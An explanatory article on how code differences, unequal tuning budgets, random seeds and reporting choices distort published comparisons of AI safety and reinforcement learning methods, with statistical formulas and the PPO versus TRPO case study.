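# Implementation-level confounds in comparisons between AI safety methods

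## What a comparison of safety methods measures besides the method

AI safety methods are techniques for making machine learning systems less likely to do harm. One method might keep a robot away from obstacles while it learns a task. Another might train a language model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Researchers judge these methods mostly by training one system with a new method and another with an existing method, then publishing both systems' scores on the same test. Readers take the higher score as evidence for the method used.

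The two systems in a comparison of safety methods usually differ in more than the method. Different people may have written the code. The inventors of the new method may have spent weeks adjusting its settings and an afternoon on the other method's, or may have had a lucky run. An implementation-level confound is a difference between the two experiments, other than the methods being compared, that affects the result and is mistaken for an effect of the method. A large enough confound produces a spurious ranking, which disappears or reverses when researchers equalize the code, tuning, number of runs and reporting.

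*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives an example from work on Atari video games. The SimPLe algorithm's developers reported that it beat an older algorithm, Rainbow, on a benchmark that allows just under two hours of game play for learning. Another group then properly tuned Rainbow for those conditions, changing only its settings and not the idea behind it, and Rainbow came out significantly stronger.

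### Runs, seeds and settings

A training run starts from a neural network whose numerical weights are random or left over from earlier training. A program then adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve performance on the training task. It draws random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights or to shuffle the training examples, and the seed is the number that fixes those draws. Running the same method with a new seed produces a different system, and sometimes a very different one. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model ended with test accuracies from 9% to 99%.

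A claim about a method needs more than one run to support it. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) separates evaluating a trained system from evaluating the method that produced it. A company choosing between two finished models can test only those two, but a researcher who says that one method beats another has to test several systems from each, because the claim covers all the systems each method would produce. Using the same list of random seeds for both methods is not enough to control for the effect of the seed, because one seed can affect the two methods quite differently.

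A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses and training does not change. A common example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that works best. The tuning budget is the number of settings tried.

A codebase is the code that implements a method, along with its default settings. These defaults can differ between codebases in ways that published descriptions of an algorithm omit. For example, some Atari games give the player several lives, and the software has an option to end a training episode whenever the player loses one. Castro points out that this option is off by default in two popular libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in two others, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. He trained DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for such games, both ways with five seeds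 each and found that the option can make a large difference to the score. A researcher who runs a new method in one library and copies another method's score from a different library may therefore be comparing methods trained under different game rules.

The existing method in a comparison is called the baseline. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) treats the baseline as an experimental control and calls it strong only if it was tuned at least as carefully as the new method and had at least as much computing power.

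A learning curve plots the score against the amount of training. Two methods can finish with the same score even if one needed ten times as much training, and a method that leads early can level off and finish behind. The single score in a results table comes from such a curve. Researchers may take it from the last saved version of the system, from the best one, or from an average over the final stretch, and they often smooth the curve first by averaging neighbouring points.

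### Rewards, costs and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward over an episode. Two algorithms for doing this recur throughout the literature on confounds. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) looks for the best policy update that keeps the shift in action probabilities within a fixed limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) restrains updates in a similar but simpler way, by removing the benefit of changing an action's probability beyond a set proportion.

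Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used set of simulated tasks, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) charge a robot for entering a hazardous area, touching or displacing a fragile vase, or, in tasks that reward speed, moving too fast. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays at or below a limit:

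$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is its average total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, and $d$ is the cost limit. (Both totals usually give slightly less weight to later events.) Bista explains that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is simpler but can fail, because an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so. Many algorithms instead use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises during training while the cost is above the limit and can fall afterwards. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some very bad episodes.

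Training a language model on preferences starts with people, or sometimes another model, marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning, often PPO, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

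### The parts of a published gap

Suppose a paper reports that a new method scores ten points above its baseline. A rough way to think about those ten points is as a sum:

$$\text{published gap} \approx \text{method} + \text{code} + \text{tuning} + \text{chance} + \text{reporting}$$

Readers want the method term, which is the difference that would remain, averaged over many seeds, if both methods ran in the same code with equal tuning and the same rule for reading scores off the curves. The code term covers differences between the two programs that aren't part of either method. Tuning covers unequal effort in choosing settings, chance covers the effect of the particular seeds, and reporting covers the choice of which number to print. Any of these terms can be negative, so a fair comparison can also show that a method is better than its published score suggested.

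Gundersen and colleagues give a much finer breakdown. They collected 41 design choices from earlier literature that can lead a machine learning study to a false conclusion, and sorted them into six groups. Several concern the people running the experiment more than the software. For example, researchers tend to fine-tune the algorithm they favour and neglect the baseline, and a team with a large computing budget can search through more settings than its competitors can.

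Differences in code can also affect a comparison when nobody chose them. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five recurring defects in the reward function, the environment model, and the description of the current state given to the agent in simulations of traffic and electric-vehicle charging. These defects can silently bias a comparison. The paper also cites the best-known case in which code accounts for most of a published gap between methods, the comparison of PPO and TRPO.

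The measured gap is only roughly the sum of the method's effect and the codebase's effect, because the two can interact. Suppose an old method scores 70 in an old codebase and 72 in a new one, while a new method scores 70 in the old codebase and 80 in the new one. A paper that compares the new method in the new codebase with the old method in the old codebase will report a gap of ten points. Switching methods adds nothing in the old codebase and eight points in the new one, and both are valid measures of the method's effect. Eight of the ten points come from combining the new method with the new codebase, so they can't be divided cleanly between the two.

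Random variation is also hard to divide among its sources. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) treated a benchmark score as the result of a series of partly random steps: drawing the data, setting the initial weights, ordering the examples and searching for hyperparameters. They varied one source at a time on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source within training, and warned that the sources' contributions are not independent, so they do not add up to the total variation.

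A bug in the code can hide how much results vary by chance. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a single framework for 51 methods of training language models, partly to remove what the paper calls "codebase-as-confound". Li then found that a component supplying the training data did not use the random seed, so runs that should have differed were identical and the results looked stable. After the bug was fixed, one method's scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

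### Bad benchmarks and bad graders

Two other problems often occur alongside confounds but need different remedies. The first is that a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 81 language models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. It found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain which models passed which prompts. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better than any single-factor model. So even when two training methods are compared on HarmBench under equal conditions, a higher score does not show that one method is better at making models refuse harmful requests in general. The second problem is that a test's format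 can be too narrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single-turn exchanges, unlike many of the settings where people use these systems.

The grader may also be faulty. Language models now do much of the grading in safety tests, deciding whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,442 human-labeled examples and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. For some attacks, a disproportionate share of the apparent success comes from judges wrongly marking harmless answers as harmful. One of these is Best-of-N, a popular attack that resubmits variations of a request until one works. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges and found only moderate agreement, so an improvement measured by one judge may not appear under another.

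A problem is a confound if it goes away when both methods use the same code, tuning, runs and reporting. A bad benchmark would still be bad, as would a bad judge that scores both methods, so neither is a confound. But if one paper used a lenient judge and another a strict one, the choice of judge confounds any comparison of their scores.

### Why safety comparisons are especially exposed

All of this applies to machine learning in general, but safety research has extra weak points. The first is that it usually needs two scores, one for performance and one for safety, and most methods can trade one for the other. A robot might earn a reward of 35 with a safety cost of 30 under one group of settings, and a reward of 30 with a safety cost of 20 under another, so the experimenter's choice of settings can make the same method look higher-performing or safer. Bista advises against choosing settings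 by reward alone in safe reinforcement learning, since accepting slightly less reward may lead to far fewer violations. Tuning a paper's own method for both scores but its baseline only for reward biases the comparison in favor of the paper's method.

Many safe methods extend an ordinary algorithm and inherit all its settings. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, changing one ordinary PPO setting more than doubled the reward of three safe methods on one task.

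Chance also affects these comparisons because the failures that matter most are rare. A controller that causes a serious accident once in every thousand episodes has about a 90% chance of causing none in a 100-episode test. It will then have the same clean record as a controller that is a hundred times safer. With so few accidents, a lucky seed or a slightly different stopping point can easily change which method appears safer. Averages make this worse because one catastrophe among hundreds of uneventful episodes barely changes the mean.

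The errors also have effects beyond the paper. Stewart and colleagues note that benchmark scores shape pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. A developer who adopts a method that only appeared to win gets less protection than they would expect from the published score, and may have rejected a baseline that would have done better with tuning.

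## How chance and unequal tuning produce a winner

If the same method is trained on six seeds, the average of the first three scores will almost certainly differ from the average of the last three. A paper that treated the two halves as different methods could report that difference as an improvement. The likely size of the difference depends on the run-to-run standard deviation, $s$, which measures how far a single run's score typically falls from the method's long-run average.

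### The gap between two identical methods

Assume for now that scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. An average over $n$ runs then has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The average size of that difference, ignoring which side came out ahead, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.80) times its standard deviation. So the expected gap between two identical methods with $n$ seeds each is:

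$$E|\text{gap}| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

With three seeds, the expected gap is $0.65s$. If scores on a safety test have a standard deviation of five points, two three-seed averages of the same method will differ by 3.3 points on average, and by more than five points in about 22% of comparisons. The expected gap is still $0.50s$ with five seeds and $0.36s$ with ten, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

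Papers often compare many methods and print the top score in bold. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, its average over three seeds has a standard deviation of $0.58s$, so the best of ten identical methods should beat the mean they share by $0.89s$ on average.

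Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, trained the same algorithm with the same code under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the learning curves barely overlapped, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.031. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the methods were equal, and researchers usually call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05.) In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten runs of TRPO split into two groups of five also looked like two different methods.

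### How many seeds a real gap needs

The same arithmetic gives the number of seeds needed to detect a method that really is better. At the 5% level, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard deviation. For the measured gap to clear that line 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. Solving for $n$ gives:

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

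Detecting a true gap of $1s$ therefore takes about 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gap of $0.5s$ takes about 63. The 80% chance of detection is the test's power. The last column below uses the same formula to give the smallest true gap that a study of each size can detect with that power.

| Seeds per method | Expected gap between two identical methods | Expected lead of the best of ten identical methods over their average | True gap detected 80% of the time |
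|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.65s$ | $0.89s$ | $2.3s$ |
| 5 | $0.50s$ | $0.69s$ | $1.8s$ |
| 10 | $0.36s$ | $0.49s$ | $1.3s$ |
| 20 | $0.25s$ | $0.34s$ | $0.9s$ |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the run-to-run standard deviation at about five points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes about 99. Many published gains are around two points, but almost no one runs 100 seeds.

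*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or the training recipe. Detecting the largest effect in the study, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Yet all three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek. The value of $s$ depends on the measure as well as the method, so a safe reinforcement learning study can have enough seeds to compare rewards but far too few to compare costs.

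Researchers also have to estimate $s$ before they can use the formula, usually from a small pilot. Colas and colleagues calculated that if five pilot runs underestimate $s$ by 40%, an ordinary error for that number of runs, the formula gives seven seeds when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives.

### Tests and intervals

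Welch's t-test is a common way to compare two methods whose scores may vary by different amounts. It divides the gap between the two averages by an estimate of that gap's standard deviation:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the measured standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of runs. Standard deviations estimated from few runs are unreliable, so the test requires a larger $t$. With three seeds per method and equal standard deviations, the threshold is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the measured gap has to be at least about 2.3 times the measured standard deviation. Small studies therefore miss most modest improvements and tend to overestimate those they detect.

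Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm, one that explored by adding random noise to the robot's actions and the other by adding it to the weights of its network. With five seeds each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the gap was not significant ($t$ was about 1.85). They calculated that a test that small had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size. With ten seeds each, the difference was significant. A result of "no significant difference" from five seeds is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good, or equally safe.

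Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If a paper compares two equal methods on eight independent tasks at the 5% level, it has about a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6% here. This brings the overall error rate back to about 5%, but raises the number of seeds needed to detect a gap of $1s$ from 16 to about 26 per method.

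Many papers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If an interval for the gap between two methods excludes zero, the gap is significant at the 5% level. Intervals narrow quickly as the first few seeds are added. In *CRAX*, the half-width fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 22% with five.

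*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a confidence interval around an average mainly describes certainty about the average and gives little information about how much individual agents vary. A thousand runs could produce a very narrow interval around a method's average score even if one run in ten produced a dangerous robot.

The bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming a bell curve. A program draws runs at random from those the researchers have, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. It repeats this thousands of times, recording the average each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages. This works badly when the original sample is too small to represent the full range of outcomes. Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm into two random groups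 and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap falsely found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%, while Welch's test came closer to 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

### When scores have two peaks

The formulas above assume that scores follow a normal distribution, but in reinforcement learning they often don't. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were statistically compatible with a normal distribution. Some of the others had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, but the usual summary, the average plus or minus one standard deviation, gave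 a range that excluded the failed runs.

Suppose a method fails on 30% of its seeds and scores well on the rest. Three seeds have a 34% chance of including no failures, in which case the average looks high and the standard deviation small. If two copies of this method are run on three seeds each, there is a 45% chance that exactly one copy has no failures. A t-test helps little, because the sample without failures doesn't show that the method also produces a cluster of low scores. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and showing individual learning curves, though a handful of runs is too few to estimate those percentiles.

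### Averages over many tasks

Researchers with only a few runs per task can still learn something by combining tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had used three or five runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew a few runs from this pool to see what a smaller study might have reported. The standard summary, the median score across games, varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs to stabilize. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median.

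Agarwal and colleagues proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, they convert the scores to a common scale, pool them across all runs and games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. One game with extremely high scores can't pull this mean upward as it could an ordinary average. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median, so it needs fewer runs. They calculate its confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game.

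The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of runs, which is a drawback for safety work because those runs may include the ones that went dangerously wrong. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the ordinary average instead, partly because anyone looking for a reliable algorithm needs a measure that includes the worst results.

Another measure is the probability of improvement. For each task $m$, let $p_m$ be the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y. The measure is the average of these chances over all $M$ tasks:

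$$\text{probability of improvement} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_M}{M}$$

When one run of each method is compared, two equally good methods each have a 50% chance of winning. If their scores follow bell curves with the same spread and centres one standard deviation apart, the better method wins 76% of the time, so the worse one still wins about one comparison in four. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this probability for published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Several of the claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of being improvements, and one had 40–50%. The measure ignores how much better the winner is, so a safety paper would also need to report the size of the gap.

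Bouthillier and colleagues based a decision rule for a single task on a similar probability, $P(A > B)$. They call method A better only if the whole confidence interval for $P(A > B)$ lies above 50% and its upper end exceeds 75%. They then simulated comparisons based on the variation in their five tasks. Comparing one run of each method produced false winners about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs, and accepting only gaps as large as a typical published improvement, almost eliminated false winners but missed about 90% of real improvements. Their own rule produced false winners about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. But keeping both error rates at 5% with this rule takes 29 runs of each method when the true probability is 75%, and more than 700 when it is below 55%.

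Researchers disagree somewhat about how far statistical methods can make up for missing runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game. Jordan and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals against a near-exact answer, calculated from about 334,000 runs for each pairing of eight algorithms with 14 simple environments. When all environments counted equally, the intervals needed 50 to 100 runs per pairing to reach their stated reliability, partly because this harder test required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. Jordan and colleagues conclude that experiments with the usual one to five seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times more computing, which is often not feasible. They recommend that researchers rely less on rankings and more on controlled experiments about how an algorithm works.

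### Chance in testing a finished language model

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so even a finished model gets a different score each time it takes a test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through mathematics tests 20 times each. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its score by up to eight points.

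They then retested published models under uniform conditions. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve the smaller R1-Distill model, which scored 28.7% on AIME'24 in the retest. One group had reported gains of 10–15% for its Open-RS models, but the first of them scored 28.9%. Of all the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, was robustly better than R1-Distill across the tests. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from a base model that had not already learned from another model's reasoning.

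These seeds control only the test. A claim about a training method, as opposed to one finished model, still needs several training runs.

### What a larger tuning budget buys

Unlike seed luck, tuning always favors the side with more attempts. Suppose a researcher tries several settings whose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best of five will score on average $1.16s$ above the mean, and the best of 50 will score $2.25s$ above it. A team that gives its own method 50 tries and the baseline five should therefore expect to win by $1.09s$ even if the methods are identical. That is more than the $0.65s$ gap expected from chance alone at three seeds.

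Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make this advantage visible. A researcher who has tried $N$ random settings can use those scores to estimate how good the best would have been after only $n$ tries. The best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, so its probability is $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is then:

$$E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

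Plotting the expected best score for every $n$ up to $N$ shows how it changes with the tuning budget and requires no extra training. Researchers tried 50 settings for each of two programs that sorted film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, but a neural network overtook it with more. Both rankings are correct for their budgets, but a table of only the final scores would have shown just one of them.

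*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimate runs slightly low. The formula treats the observed scores as the only possible ones and samples from them with replacement, so 50 draws from 50 scores will miss the best one 36% of the time. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased version and warned that bootstrap intervals around the original estimate are poor.

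Dodge and colleagues also used their curves to estimate how much tuning lay behind published results. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed two tries for its expected best score to match its published score, while the new model from the same paper needed 20. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, took 55 tries and about 18 days on a graphics processor. The BiDAF paper had reported no tuning budget, which was normal. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% reported the number of settings tried and 8% reported the range searched.

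Giving both methods the same number of tries does not fully solve the problem, because one may have a well-known range of good settings while the other requires a much wider search. The results also depend on the search technique. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned PPO with several automatic tools on a simple task in which the agent swings a two-link arm up to a set height. Each tool had a budget equal to ten full training runs. When searching the full range of settings, one tool reached an average penalty (lower is better) of 71 and another reached 305.

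A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that more tuning for that method would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

### Separating lucky runs from better settings

The best of 50 tries wins partly because its settings are good and partly because its seed was lucky. A fresh-seed rerun, which repeats the chosen settings with seeds that played no part in choosing them, separates the two. Let $\sigma_{\text{set}}$ be the standard deviation due to settings and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ the standard deviation due to seeds, and suppose that the researcher runs each setting once. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead that survives the rerun is on average:

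$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{set}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{set}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{set}} = 3$ points and $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 4$, which combine to a standard deviation of 5. For two identical methods, the best of 50 tries will score about 11.2 points above the average and the best of five about 5.8, so the published gap is 5.4 points. On fresh seeds, each lead shrinks to 36% of its original size, leaving a gap of about 2.0. The rerun therefore removes the 3.4 points that were due to luck, but not the 2.0 that come from the unequal tuning budget. Anyone who uses the selected settings will get that remaining advantage, but the other method would have had it too with 50 tries.

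Eimer and colleagues found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to choose them. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and final testing, and note that reinforcement learning papers rarely report which seeds they used for either.

Choosing by the test score creates the same problem. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined Orcetra, a program that selects and tunes machine learning models automatically, and found that its reported score was the highest of many evaluations on the test data. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the test errors that differ between candidates, the best of $K$ candidates gains up to about $\tau\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ by luck. Errors that all candidates share cancel out. Orcetra's median lead over its rivals on 382 datasets was 0.10 percentage points, and this selection could have added up to about ten times as much. The gain from luck also grows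 with $K$, so a program that selects this way will appear to use extra computing time unusually well.

The Atari study contains a similar case. The published score of one algorithm, CURL, used a maximum over evaluations, while the score of another, DER, came from the end of training. CURL appeared to beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER did far better than CURL.

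Even many fresh seeds can't average away the luck of the tuning search itself, because every rerun uses the settings that the search happened to find. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this luck by repeating whole searches, 20 times for each search technique and up to 200 tries per search. On average, the choice of settings added about as much variation as the random initial weights did. If runs that share one search have variance $V$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of their average is:

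$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term shrinks as the number of runs $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. Even on the most favorable of the five tasks, 100 reruns that changed only the initial weights, the usual practice, estimated a method's performance no more precisely than about two complete repetitions with a new search each time.

Varying everything else between reruns, including the split between training and test data, lowers the correlation and recovers much of the lost precision. A hundred such reruns took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred complete repetitions.

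## Whether PPO beats TRPO when both get the same code details

John Schulman and colleagues published TRPO in 2015 and PPO in 2017. PPO was simpler, and in their tests it learned faster than TRPO on many simulated control tasks. Most researchers credited its new update rule. PPO became one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms and was later used to train language models on human preferences. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues listed nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. They ran both algorithms with and without the additions and found that the additions accounted for most of PPO's lead.

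### Two ways to limit an update

Both algorithms collect a batch of experience with the current policy $\pi$ and use it to find a better policy $\pi_\theta$. For each action $a$ taken in a state $s$, they calculate how much more likely the new policy is to choose it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

They also estimate the action's advantage, $A$, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average action in that state. The estimate relies on a second neural network, the value network, which predicts future reward. Raising $\rho$ for actions with a positive advantage should improve the policy, but only near the current one, because the experience came from that policy. TRPO therefore sets an explicit limit:

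$$\max_\theta \; E[\rho A] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice TRPO averages it over the states in the batch, calculates a promising direction for the update, and shortens the step until the average is within the limit $\delta$. This takes a lot of computing. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective:

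$$\max_\theta \; E\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the range's nearest endpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an action stops improving the objective once it is 20% more likely than before if its advantage is positive, or 20% less likely if its advantage is negative.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratios outside the clipping range, but it doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and a large step can push ratios outside the range. Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios during training on Humanoid, a simulated human body, and found that PPO's largest ratio consistently exceeded $1+\varepsilon$.

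### The nine additions

| Addition | What the PPO code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Removes the benefit of moving a value prediction too far in one update |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a running standard deviation |
| Weight initialization | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training |
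| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales the agent's inputs to an average of zero and a variance of one |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off inputs outside a range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any update whose gradient has a total length above 0.5 |

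Value clipping applies PPO's idea to the value network. The PPO paper trained this network by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction $V$ and a target. The code instead minimizes the larger of two squared differences:

$$L = \max\Big[(V - V_{\text{target}})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose the old prediction is 10, the target is 12, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the new prediction is 10.1, both terms equal $1.9^2$, or 3.61. If it is 10.5, the first term falls to 2.25, but the second stays at $1.8^2$, or 3.24, its value at 10.2. The loss is the larger term, so moving the prediction past 10.2 doesn't reduce it until the next batch.

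Reward scaling keeps a discounted running total of the rewards so far and divides each new reward by that total's standard deviation:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\text{sd}(R_1, \ldots, R_t)}$$

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, usually with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. The standard deviation changes as the agent improves, so the same event can produce a different training reward later. Scaling also affects value clipping, since a limit of 0.2 per batch would barely let a value network change if its predictions run into the hundreds. In safe reinforcement learning, code that scales the reward but not the cost would also change the effect of a given penalty weight.

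Learning-rate annealing usually follows a straight line from the initial rate $\alpha_0$ to zero over a planned $T$ steps:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the standard PPO code starts with a learning rate of 0.0003 for simulated robots. The rate falls to 0.00015 halfway through training and 0.00003 with a tenth of training left, so the policy changes less near the end. Because the rate depends on the planned length of the run, the first million steps of a ten-million-step run differ from a complete one-million-step run.

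### Crossing the method with the code

Engstrom and colleagues first tested the top four additions in the table by training PPO with all 16 combinations of them on Humanoid and on Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs. They used five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards. They found no evidence that value clipping helped.

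They then built the two versions missing from the published comparison. PPO-M is PPO without the additions, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. With ordinary PPO and TRPO, these make a two-by-two design in which each method runs with and without the additions. Every average comes from at least 80 trained agents. In Hopper, the third task, the agent controls a one-legged robot.

| PPO score v. TRPO score | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper |
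|---|---|---|---|
| Additions in PPO only | 806 v. 586 (PPO by 220) | 3,292 v. 2,791 (PPO by 501) | 2,513 v. 2,043 (PPO by 470) |
| Additions in both | 806 v. 1,030 (TRPO by 224) | 3,292 v. 3,050 (PPO by 242) | 2,513 v. 2,466 (PPO by 47) |
| Additions in neither | 674 v. 586 (PPO by 88) | 2,735 v. 2,791 (TRPO by 56) | 2,142 v. 2,043 (PPO by 99) |

The top row shows the usual comparison, which PPO wins easily on every task. Giving TRPO the additions turns PPO's lead of 220 on Humanoid into a deficit of 224, cuts its lead on Hopper by nine-tenths, and halves its lead on Walker2d.

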